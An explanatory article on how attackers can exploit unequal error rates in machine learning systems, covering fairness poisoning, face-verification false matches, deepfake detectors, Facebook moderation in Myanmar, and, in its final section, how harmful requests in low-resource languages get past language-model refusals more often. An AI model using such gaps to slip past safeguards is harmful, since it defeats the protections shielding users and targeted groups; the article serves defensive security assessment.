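# How attackers exploit unfairness in machine learning systems

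## What makes a fairness failure a security vulnerability

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to score loan applications, employers use them to sort résumés, and public agencies use them to screen benefit claims. The models are often less accurate for some groups than for others, commonly because the training examples include few members of a group or have labels that reflect past discrimination. Researchers in algorithmic fairness usually study whether these differences are unjust and how developers can reduce them.

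A separate field, adversarial machine learning, studies deliberate attempts to make models fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes ordinary inaccuracy from the field's scope. Fairness researchers, meanwhile, have seldom considered attackers. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* that most fairness methods assume a benevolent developer. As a result, neither field fully covers unequal error rates that a fraudster can use.

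### Measuring a gap

A protected group is a group of people who share an attribute, such as sex, race, age or language, and whom a system should not treat worse because of it. An error gap is a difference between groups in how often the system makes a given kind of error. For a model that answers yes or no, a false positive is a wrong yes and a false negative is a wrong no.

Suppose an agency uses a model to screen claims for an emergency grant and pays every claim the model approves. People can file in either of two languages, and investigators later determine which claims were genuine. The counts in this example are invented.

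| | Claims in language A | Claims in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, approved | 720 | 640 |
| Genuine, refused (false negatives) | 80 | 160 |
| Fraudulent, approved (false positives) | 20 | 60 |
| Fraudulent, refused | 180 | 140 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The demographic parity difference is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. The model approves 740 of the 1,000 claims in language A and 700 of the 1,000 in language B, so the difference is 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04. For more than two groups, the open-source toolkit Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest (*Common fairness metrics*).

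The equalized odds difference accounts for whether each claim is genuine. The true positive rate, here the share of genuine claims that the model approves, is 720/800 = 0.90 for language A and 640/800 = 0.80 for language B, a gap of 0.10. The false positive rate, the share of fraudulent claims that the model approves, is 20/200 = 0.10 for language A and 60/200 = 0.30 for language B, a gap of 0.20. The equalized odds difference is the larger gap, 0.20.

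Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, write both measures compactly, with Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the truth and S for the group (they call the first one statistical parity difference):

- Demographic parity difference = |P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0)|
- Equalized odds difference = the larger, over y = 0 and y = 1, of |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=0)|

Both range from 0 to 1 and reach 1 if the model's output is yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other.

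In the grant example, demographic parity and equalized odds give very different impressions. Approval rates are almost equal because the model rejects more honest claims in language B but also approves more fraudulent ones. An agency that monitored only demographic parity would see a gap of four percentage points and miss that fraud succeeds three times as often in one language as in the other. A third common measure, equal opportunity, would also miss this because it compares only true positive rates. The equalized odds difference does not show which of its two gaps was larger, so anyone checking for abuse should keep the separate rates. Sample size also matters, as Fairlearn's documentation warns for finely divided groups. With 20 fraudulent claims per language instead of 200, a result of two approvals against six could easily be chance.

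### How attackers reach a model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers make the white-box assumption mainly to test a system against the strongest attacker it could face.

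An evasion attack chooses or alters inputs to a trained model to cause errors. A poisoning attack adds or changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph.

### Using a gap and making one

An attacker can exploit an existing error gap, or create or widen one. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, distinguish poisoning that amplifies bias during training from attacks that exploit existing bias after deployment. Their attack is of the second kind. They took a production-grade classifier built to detect sexual images and searched automatically for changes to face photographs that made its scores differ between demographic groups. They then used the classifier's scores for the altered photographs to sort the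 faces by group. The attack required no access to the training data or the model's parameters. It would harm the people in the photographs, while the classifier's owner would supply the computing and might well be blamed.

More often, attackers benefit directly from the error. In the grant example, a fraudster files a claim in language B and collects the money. The agency loses the payment, and if the fraudster used a stolen identity, the victim may find that someone has already drawn a grant in their name. Honest speakers of language B, whom the model already refuses more often, may then face extra checks because their language has become associated with fraud.

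Fraudsters can make a lot of money when an identity check falsely accepts them. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face checks that several US state workforce agencies relied on. Some people wore masks and others submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else, all to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, lists an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition that cost more than $77 million. These cases don't show that the fraudsters sought out groups of faces that the systems handled badly.

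When an attacker creates the gap between groups, the protected group is usually the intended victim. Chan and Tong describe such an attacker as trying to increase the disparity between groups while preserving overall performance, so that nobody notices unless they monitor the affected group. This makes fairness poisoning harder to detect than cruder poisoning, which ruins a model for everyone and usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Solans and colleagues imagined two kinds of attacker: the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending who biases the sampling of training data against one group, and a minority of ill-intentioned people who answer an online survey that will be used to train a model.

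The idea had already reached a general readership in October 2018, when Yeung (2018), a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in a Scientific American opinion article, *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, that attackers might inject bias into training data on purpose. Firms could use an algorithm to mask discriminatory lending or hiring, hate groups could use one to exclude people, and foreign states could use one to undermine trust in government. A company might also publish biased data mainly to harm a competitor, hoping the competitor would train on it and damage its own product.

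Yeung described no case of anyone doing this, so the article is best read as a forecast. Yeung predicted that deliberate bias would be simple to inject and effective. Solans and colleagues supported this on research data in 2020 by showing that a limited number of altered training examples could create disparities without much effect on overall accuracy. Yeung also predicted that attackers would have plausible deniability, since they could train on data already known to contain bias and claim ignorance. This second prediction is hard to check because a successful attack of this kind would look like ordinary bias.

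### Three conditions

Whether an error gap counts as a vulnerability depends partly on the definition used. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* collects many definitions, most of them close to a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". Some include accidental triggering, and under those almost any harmful error gap would qualify. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, is narrower, requiring conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The grant agency surely has an implicit policy that fraudulent claims should not be paid, and the false positives in language B violate it. When the model refuses an honest claimant, the agency fails in a duty of fairness but breaks no security policy.

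For practical purposes, an error gap between groups becomes a vulnerability when an attacker gains from the errors, can steer towards the group with more errors, and can find out where the model is weak. The same attacker must meet all three conditions.

The condition people most easily take for granted is that the attacker must gain something from the failure. The gain need not be money, since getting a banned post past a filter or passing an identity check under another name may be worth as much to the attacker.

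Steering does not require the attacker to belong to the group. A fraudster can choose the language of a form, pick whose stolen identity to use, recruit an accomplice or alter an image. Some attributes are harder to adopt than others. Changing a language setting takes one click, but a person who must appear before an official can do little about their apparent age.

An attacker may need no technical skill to find the weakness if someone has published accuracy figures by group. Otherwise the attacker can submit trial claims, and a few dozen in each language would usually reveal a difference as large as that between 10 and 30 per cent. An attacker who cannot query the system freely may be able to train a substitute model and hope that the real system shares its weaknesses, a method that Vassilev and colleagues describe for evasion attacks in general.

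The false positive gap in the grant example meets all three conditions. Fraudsters gain a payment, can steer their claims by choosing a language on the form, and can learn about the gap by filing trial claims. The example also shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to the risk. Across both languages, the model approves 80 of 400 fraudulent claims, or 20 per cent. If the 200 fraudsters who filed in language A switch to language B, and the model treats them like the others there, the same model will approve about 120 of the 400, or 30 per cent. A test on last year's mix of claims would have predicted 20 per cent.

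A résumé filter of the sort that Fairlearn describes is more likely to reject qualified women because of the organisation's bias towards men. An outsider could easily learn of this pattern and trigger it by applying under a woman's name, but would only get a rejection. The filter is still worth repairing, because women lose interviews they deserved and the employer loses good candidates. But a security tester has no outside attacker to simulate, since an outsider gains nothing from the bias.

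The filter becomes a security vulnerability if the employer wants to keep women out, or if a rival wants the employer to hire badly. Either one benefits from the wrongful rejections and may tamper with the training data to cause more of them. An attacker who creates a gap this way also doesn't have to search for it. Whether a gap meets the conditions therefore depends on the threat model, and can't be determined from a fairness score alone.

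Yeung disagreed, arguing that motive may not matter because any bias is a structural flaw. Solans and colleagues likewise observed that careless labelling can introduce the same inequities as deliberate poisoning. This view seems right for the person the model wrongly refuses and for much of the repair work, but it is less convincing as advice on testing. The rate of accidental errors depends on how often affected people happen to use the system, while an attacker repeatedly submits the cases most likely to fail.

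### Grades of evidence

Claims about these attacks rest on very different kinds of evidence, and three grades keep them apart.

- Documented in the field: someone used the attack against a working system for their own ends, and a record of it exists. The ID.me frauds are an example.
- Demonstrated on a deployed system: researchers or authorised testers made the attack succeed against a product or model in actual use. Vassilev and colleagues mention an evasion attack that worked universally against the malware detector of the security company Cylance, and they class it as a demonstration that led to no attacks in the wild.
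- Demonstrated on a benchmark: the attack succeeded in an experiment on research data, usually against a model that the researchers trained themselves. Solans and colleagues used 2,000 synthetic records and a dataset of more than 6,000 people for predicting reoffending.

Some catalogues mix real attacks with tests. The case studies announced in MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) draw on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises", in which a friendly team plays the attacker. Readers have to check which kind each case is.

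A grade also applies to a particular claim rather than a whole incident. The ID.me cases are field evidence that people gain from fooling a face check, but they provide no evidence on whether anyone sought out a group for which the check is weak.

A lower grade can also mean a different kind of attack, not just a weaker version of the same one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation that much of the research literature focuses on. A benchmark study built around optimised attacks can therefore overestimate the skill real attackers will use and still miss simple methods that work.

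## Judging whether attackers can use an error gap in identity checks

Banks and benefit agencies often check identity remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software decides whether the two pictures show the same person, a task called one-to-one face verification. It is a good example for applying the three conditions for a vulnerability (the attacker gains from the error, can steer towards it and can find it), because fraudsters have an obvious motive and NIST has measured the errors for each group on millions of photographs.

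### How a face check decides

A neural network turns each of the two photographs into a list of numbers, called a template, that describes the face. The software compares the templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the system's owner chose, the system accepts that both photographs show the same person.

A false match occurs when the similarity score for photographs of two different people reaches the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the score for two photographs of the same person falls below it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the two errors affect different parties. A false non-match inconveniences a legitimate user, who can usually try again, while a false match is a security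 concern for the owner because it lets an impostor in.

Nearly all systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. If pictures of two different women from one region tend to get higher similarity scores than pictures of two different men from another, the same threshold produces more false matches among the women. According to Grother and colleagues, many academic studies don't show this effect because they hold the false match rate constant and compare only false non-matches. A buyer given fairness figures by a vendor should therefore ask for both error rates for each group, at the threshold the system will use.

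### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from US police bookings, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The researchers compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among the oldest and youngest people than the middle-aged. But the pattern depended on the developer, and a number of algorithms from China had low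 false positive rates on East Asian faces.

The gap is therefore largest in false positives, the error that helps an impostor. Better cameras won't remove it. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of these tests, attributes false negatives largely to poor photographs but notes that false positives occur even in pristine ones. It gives under-representation in training data as one possible cause.

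The 2019 tests involved no attackers. Grother and colleagues compared photographs of different people who had not tried to pass for each other, and some of the algorithms were prototypes. They also caution that impostors almost never turn up at some access points, where only the false negative rate matters.

### How large the gap is now

For tables last updated in March 2025, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then compared people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The tables report the lowest and highest false match rates across 50 groups, and the ratio between them.

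*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June 2026 talk to computer dependability researchers, gave false match rates for one recent algorithm, innovatrics_011, at the same nominal setting. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 if both were born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. The highest of these rates is about 15 times the lowest. Even the Polish rate is above the nominal rate, so the nominal rate understates the risk from an impostor who resembles the target in sex, age and origin.

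A ratio of 15 is smaller than many of those in 2019, but it covers only young men. A second chart in Grother's slides, for a different algorithm, also separates people by sex and age. Its highest entry is about 1 in 150, more than 200 times the nominal rate. Verihubs, an identity verification vendor, cites a wider gap from a 2022 NIST report. At one threshold, the rate was 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and roughly 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a ratio of about 700. The gaps have not closed since, judging by Singal's (2026) September summary of NIST's latest results, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

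*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) points out that the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's becomes unstable when the best group's rate is close to zero. An attacker cares about the worst rate, not the ratio. A system with rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for its best and worst groups has a ratio of 10, yet it is much harder to beat than one with rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, whose ratio is only 2.

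The same study shows why it is unsafe to assume which group has the highest error rate. It tested nine image-and-language models as face verifiers, eight general-purpose and one trained for face analysis. One general-purpose model produced no usable scores. On one of the two benchmarks, white people had the highest error rate in five of the remaining eight models, unlike in most dedicated face recognition systems. All of these models were far less accurate than dedicated systems, so few owners would rely on one for an identity check today, but anyone who did would have to measure each group's error rate on that model.

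### From an error rate to a number of attempts

Suppose an impostor makes n attempts, each with the same chance p of a false match, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. NIST (2022) uses a formula of this form to estimate false alarms when a system compares one face with a whole database. Setting the chance to one half gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 0.69 / p when p is small.

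At a false match rate of 0.00003, an attacker needs about 23,100 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At a rate 100 times higher, 0.003, the attacker needs about 231. The table also includes the Polish and Ghanaian rates from the 2026 talk. Its last column shows the case where the owner locks an account after five failures, so the attacker must keep moving to new stolen identities.

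| False match rate | Attempts for an even chance | Stolen identities needed, five tries on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 (nominal) | 23,100 | 4,600 to 23,100 |
| 1 in 24,000 (men born in Poland) | 16,600 | 3,300 to 16,600 |
| 1 in 1,550 (men born in Ghana) | 1,070 | 215 to 1,070 |
| 0.003 (100 times nominal) | 231 | 47 to 231 |

The last column gives a range because the assumption that attempts are independent is the weakest one. If one person tries repeatedly to pass as the same victim, the software compares nearly the same two faces each time and tends to return nearly the same score. The lower figure assumes that every retry is an independent chance, and the higher one that retries never help. The true value is probably nearer the higher figure. Retry limits on each account therefore protect less than they appear to, since the attempts they block were unlikely to succeed anyway. Limiting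 how many accounts one face, device or address can try would hinder this attacker more.

In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, emphasised that nearly all the false match rates in NIST's 2019 comparisons between countries were below 1 per cent, however large the ratios between them. This is a fair answer to someone worried about an occasional mix-up, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a rate of 1 per cent, 69 independent tries give an even chance of at least one false match.

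Attackers do make large numbers of attempts, including more than 80,000 against ID.me's checks. If that many ordinary impostors had simply shown their own faces, a false match rate of 0.00003 would have let in two or three of them, and a rate of 0.003 would have let in about 240.

### Liveness checks and the choice of target

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the user to turn their head. It doesn't stop an impostor who shows their own live face and hopes for a false match, but it does hinder an attacker who submits many photographs of other people, because each attempt must pass both the liveness check and the face match. If one photograph in ten passes the liveness check, and passing is unrelated to the similarity score, the number of attempts rises from 231 to about 2,310.

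An attacker who has a picture of the victim doesn't need a false match, so the gap in false match rates is irrelevant to this attack. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and corporate websites as easy sources of face photographs. Such a picture should score highly whatever the victim's group, so the defence depends on liveness detection and on whether the attacker can bypass the camera. ROC (2024), a face recognition vendor, called bypassing the camera to feed in images the biggest threat to identity checks on mobile phones, ahead of deepfakes themselves. The system's owner would need to know what share of fake presentations the liveness check lets through for each group.

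An attacker's odds depend most on whose account he targets. Grother's figure of 1 in 1,550 applies to an impostor born in Ghana who attacks the account of someone else born in Ghana. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate is 1 in a million, at the bottom of the chart. A Polish fraudster who chose Ghanaian accounts because of the published figures, and used his own face, would do much worse than if he attacked other Poles.

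An impostor who relies on their own face must therefore belong to the weak group or recruit somebody who does. Age and sex restrict the choice further. In an annex to its study, NIST (2019) noted that women over 65 often produce the highest false match rates, and those rates apply when the impostor is also a woman over 65. Close relatives are an exception. Grother quotes Apple as claiming a false match rate of about 1 in a million for its Face ID phone lock and warning that the probability is higher for twins and for siblings who look alike.

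### Altered photographs within one group

In the attacks described so far, the impostor did not alter the image. In an older experiment, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020, *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*) slightly changed the pixels in an attacker's photograph until a face recognition model misidentified it as a chosen victim. They capped the average change at 1.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which keeps it hard to see.

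The attack succeeded for 10.4 per cent of attacker and victim pairs across random samples of 100 people, and for 25.65 per cent when the attackers and victims were all young white men. With a looser cap of 2, 31.85 per cent of attacks succeeded on victims of a different skin colour, compared with about 40 per cent on victims of a different sex or age. Presumably the image needs less change to cross the boundary between two identities when the faces already look alike.

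The result is consistent with the NIST data, in which impersonation works best within a group, but it doesn't show that a badly served group is easier to attack. The researchers ran the same-group test only on young white men, and white people made up most of the dataset. With the looser cap, one white woman could impersonate 58 per cent of the people in the dataset, while one Indian man could impersonate only 6.5 per cent. The majority group had the advantage as attackers in that experiment, perhaps because more of the available victims resembled them.

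The setting also favoured the attacker, who knew every parameter of the model. The model had to pick one of 2,622 celebrities, which is a different task from comparing a selfie with a document. When Li and colleagues tried 10,000 of the altered images on a second model, it identified none of them as the intended victim. When a single alteration had to work on three photographs of the attacker instead of one, success under the looser cap fell from 39.9 to 0.6 per cent. This is benchmark evidence from 2020 about one old model, and it does not estimate the risk to a current identity check.

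### When the attacker chooses the face

Deepfakes remove the main obstacle that a live impostor faces, because someone who generates a face for an invented applicant can give it any apparent age, sex or skin colour with no extra effort. Someone impersonating a real person has less freedom, but can still choose whose identity to steal. Many identity checks therefore include a detector meant to tell real images from fake ones, and an attacker benefits when it misses a fake.

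Developers usually summarise detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC is calculated over all groups together and across every possible threshold, but an attacker submits one face to a detector set at one threshold. So a detector can have an excellent AUC and still miss many more fakes in some groups than in others.

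*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) measured two detectors across 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. The detectors had AUCs of 0.985 and 0.990, but the share of fakes they caught was 15.8 and 15.4 percentage points lower in the worst group than in the best. Another model assigned the group labels, so some of them will be wrong. The paper's proposed correction improved overall accuracy but left gaps of about 14 to 15 points in the share of fakes caught.

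In an invented example, a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes in one group and 80 per cent in another. An attacker whose attempts are independent would need 14 tries for at least an even chance of getting past it in the first group and 4 in the second. Both numbers are far smaller than those for false matches. A limit of five tries would stop most attackers who use fakes from the first group, but fewer than half of those who use fakes from the second.

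Other published gaps concern false alarms, in which a detector flags a real face as fake. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) compared ten existing detectors on more than 329,000 images. The detectors' AUCs were about 98 to 99 per cent, yet their equalized odds differences across six combinations of sex and skin tone ranged from 9.6 to 21.4 points. The paper emphasises the disparity in false alarms. One detector flagged up to 33 per cent of real faces in the worst-affected dark-skinned group. This is a serious failure for honest applicants, but it doesn't admit an impostor. It would help only an attacker with another aim, such as getting a genuine recording dismissed as a fake.

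Some of the largest gaps may also come from very small groups. When Ezeakunne and colleagues tested the detectors on four smaller datasets separately, several gaps on one of them were exactly 12.5, 37.5 or 87.5 per cent, which are fractions that a group of eight images would produce. A tester who sees such numbers should ask for the counts before treating the gap as a weakness.

The software an attacker uses to make a fake probably matters more than the choice of face. Brown and Russell trained the same two types of detector on several kinds of manipulated video and tested them on a kind that wasn't in the training data. The AUCs fell to 0.58 and 0.52, little better than guessing. Using an unfamiliar generator would help an attacker more than exploiting any of the gaps between groups that Brown and Russell measured on familiar fakes.

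### Whether fraudsters already do this

The claim that attackers choose victims from demographic groups on which an identity check makes more errors is still a prediction. There is no sign that anyone chose victims this way in the frauds against ID.me and the foreign tax authority. Brown and Russell write that adversaries can exploit detectors' blind spots by targeting vulnerable populations, but they describe no incident. There is no record of such a fraud in the NIST figures or the 2020 experiment either.

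The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody exploits the error gap. A successful false match looks to the owner like an ordinary login, and an investigator who later discovers the fraud would also have to learn why the fraudster picked that victim. But fraudsters have simpler methods that work on every group, and testing has begun to cover them. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its trials of remote identity verification to deepfakes and AI-generated documents.

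### Verdicts

A gap in false match rates meets the first condition wherever a match releases money or opens an account. It meets the third if the attacker can learn which algorithm the system uses, because NIST publishes results by group for each algorithm it tests. The steering condition is doubtful because a live impostor has to resemble people in the group with the higher false match rate.

The gap is therefore a real but limited vulnerability. Fixing it is urgent where nobody watches the applicant, stolen identities are plentiful, and one person can try many accounts. It is a much lower priority at a staffed office door with few impostors. The system's owner should decide how urgent the fix is from the highest false match rate of any group at the operating threshold and the number of different accounts an attacker could try before being noticed.

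When a system verifies a user's claimed identity, a gap between groups in false non-matches is not a security vulnerability, because an attacker gains nothing when the system turns away an honest user. The gap is a vulnerability in a system that searches a database for people applying twice under different names. There, a false non-match hides the fraud, as Grother and colleagues note, so a fraudster from a group with more false non-matches is more likely to go undetected.

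A gap in the share of fakes a deepfake detector catches meets the first two conditions more easily than a gap in false matches does, because a missed fake lets the attacker in and the attacker can often choose the face. Whether it meets the third depends on access to the detector. Anyone can privately measure the gap in an openly available detector, but measuring it in a hidden one requires trial submissions that the owner may notice. An owner should treat a measured gap of 15 points as a vulnerability even though the evidence comes from benchmarks, but should first check how the detector performs on fakes from new generators. A gap in false alarms doesn't meet the first condition for an impostor, but the owner should still fix it because it is unfair to honest applicants.

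## Testing moderation systems and language models across languages and groups

Social media platforms use software and human reviewers to find and remove hateful posts, and developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. Both safeguards can miss more harmful text in some languages than in others. Anyone with a translation tool can try to exploit these gaps, whereas an impostor at a face check has to resemble the victim. The best-documented case of organised abuse where moderation was weak comes from Myanmar.

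### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's military began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers burned villages and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Most people in the country who used the internet did so mainly through Facebook.

The UN later set up the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) to collect evidence for prosecutions. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook Pages from July to December 2017 and identified thousands of hateful posts. The Pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. They often shared creators, administrators or editors, and identical material appeared on several of them within minutes. Dawn reported that investigators also traced posts to IP addresses the military used. Of the 43 Pages, 37 had no outward link to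 the military, and The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that 30 of those carried hate speech.

Facebook announced in 2018 that it had removed seemingly independent news and opinion Pages that covertly pushed the Myanmar military's messages. The company estimated that the operation reached up to 12 million users in total, according to Time. In April 2020 it removed a second network, which it attributed to members of the Myanmar police. Many of that network's Pages and accounts had inflamed hostility to the Rohingya before, during and after the 2017 violence, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020).

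There is also good evidence that Facebook's moderation in Myanmar was weak. In 2015 Facebook had two content monitors who spoke Burmese, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. In *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (myanmarinternet.info, 2022), campaigners from Myanmar say they briefed Facebook executives about hate speech in 2012 and 2013 and got no reply to their follow-up emails. A Rohingya activist told Amnesty International that Facebook had rejected his report of a hateful post, saying the post did not break its rules. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

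For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook paid for, the non-profit consultancy BSR spoke to about 60 people affected by the platform or familiar with it. Most thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. Some doubted that software could cope with Burmese, since there was little translated text to train it on. Warofka (2018) replied for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* and accepted that the company had not done enough before that year. By then it had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar languages. Warofka added that automatic detection was harder because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding that stores Burmese characters differently from the international Unicode standard.

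As a sign of progress, Warofka reported that Facebook itself had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017. Users presumably reported the rest. But the figure excludes hateful posts that nobody caught, so a platform that removes 100 posts and finds 63 of them itself may have missed 50 others or 5,000.

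### Deliberate use and the reasons for it

The evidence shows that the military used Facebook deliberately, in a coordinated way and under false identities. The claim that it took advantage of an error gap between languages is only an inference. IIMM's summary does not give weak moderation as a reason for the campaign, and a simpler explanation is that the military wrote in Burmese on Facebook because its audience was there. It had no need to choose a language for its weak moderation, and it could see that its posts stayed up without having to run any tests.

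No one has measured the gap between Facebook's miss rates for hate speech in Burmese and in English, either. The UN mission regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech for individual countries, so outsiders could not compare the two. The link from posts to violence is also uncertain. The mission called for an independent examination of it, and BSR described it as not fully understood. On the grades of evidence set out earlier, Myanmar is field evidence of organised abuse on a badly moderated service, but not that attackers went looking for a language with more moderation errors.

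The case also suggests that testers should look beyond the text of posts. Facebook removed the 37 disguised Pages for misrepresenting who ran them. A perfect classifier of Burmese hate speech would have caught many of their posts but would not have revealed that one organisation ran them all. People BSR interviewed suggested searching for copied text and comparing IP addresses, methods that work much the same way in any language.

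Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) covers 232 Facebook posts that the group identified between August 2025 and July 2026 and judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. After a month, 132 were gone, though some users may have deleted their own posts. The group reported the other 100, and Facebook upheld three of the reports. Appeals led to 13 more removals, which left 84 posts online, or 36 per cent of the original 232. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and the group suspects that some reports timed out. The figures show that a lot of hate speech stays online, but not whether moderation is worse in Burmese than in other languages, because the posts were not a random sample and there was no matching set in another language. The group did not identify a coordinated campaign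 comparable to that of 2017.

### Wrongful removals and mass reporting

Moderation can also remove harmless posts, and it may do so more often for a minority. A classifier can mislabel a dialect as abuse or flag a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. BSR listed a related risk, the removal of posts meant to expose human rights violations.

An attacker on a social network can benefit from false alarms, which gave an impostor nothing in the identity checks discussed earlier. Suppose a platform's review wrongly removes 2 per cent of harmless posts by one group and 6 per cent by another (invented figures). A hostile crowd that reports 1,000 harmless posts from each group would get 20 of the first group's posts removed and 60 of the second's. The crowd can watch which posts disappear, learn where reporting works, and choose whose posts to report next.

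Mass reporting works only if a report changes how the platform treats a post. If a report just reruns software that has already checked the post, the people reporting gain little. Mass reporting becomes dangerous if a report sends the post to a less careful reviewer, or if the platform counts the number of reports as evidence against it.

The Myanmar evidence doesn't settle whether hostile groups have exploited such a gap, because it mostly concerns hateful posts that stayed up. Human Rights Myanmar's 100 reports of hateful posts rarely got anything removed, but the group did not test the effect of many reports against one harmless post. To demonstrate the attack, an investigator would need signs that the people reporting had coordinated, proof that the posts broke no rule, and evidence that similar posts by another group survived a similar number of reports. Without the comparison between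 groups, the case would show abuse of the reporting system but not of an error gap.

### Why refusals may carry over poorly from English

Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it when it declines. Most of this material is in English, so whether the model refuses a harmful request in Bengali depends on whether it processes the request much as it would in English.

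The ability to answer comes largely from earlier training on far more text in many languages. A model can therefore learn enough Bengali to give a useful answer without learning to refuse reliably in Bengali. In a language it barely knows, it may produce nonsense that is useless to an attacker. If so, the danger would be greatest in languages that a model handles moderately well, but this is a hypothesis that the published results only partly support.

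### Unsafe answers by language

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) put harmful requests to six models in ten languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The requests came from two test sets, 200 from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to plain requests, which have no added trick to get round the refusal.

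| Model | English, HarmBench | Lowest, HarmBench | Highest, HarmBench | English, AdvBench | Highest, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 3.0 (German) | 8.0 (Bengali) | 0.2 | 0.8 (Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 (Bengali) | 6.0 (English, Swahili) | 0.4 | 1.5 (Swahili) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 11.5 (English) | 47.5 (Telugu) | 0.6 | 51.2 (Telugu) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 2.0 (English) | 39.5 (Swahili) | 0.0 | 44.8 (Swahili) |
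| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 6.0 (English) | 54.0 (Bengali) | 1.7 | 51.9 (Bengali) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.0 (Spanish) | 49.5 (Telugu) | 3.7 | 35.2 (Telugu) |

On HarmBench, the gaps are 36 to 48 percentage points for the four open models, which anyone can download, and about five points for the two commercial models. Atil and colleagues describe English as the safest language for the open models, but in their own results one of these models, Llama 70B, gave unsafe answers more than three times as often in English as in Spanish.

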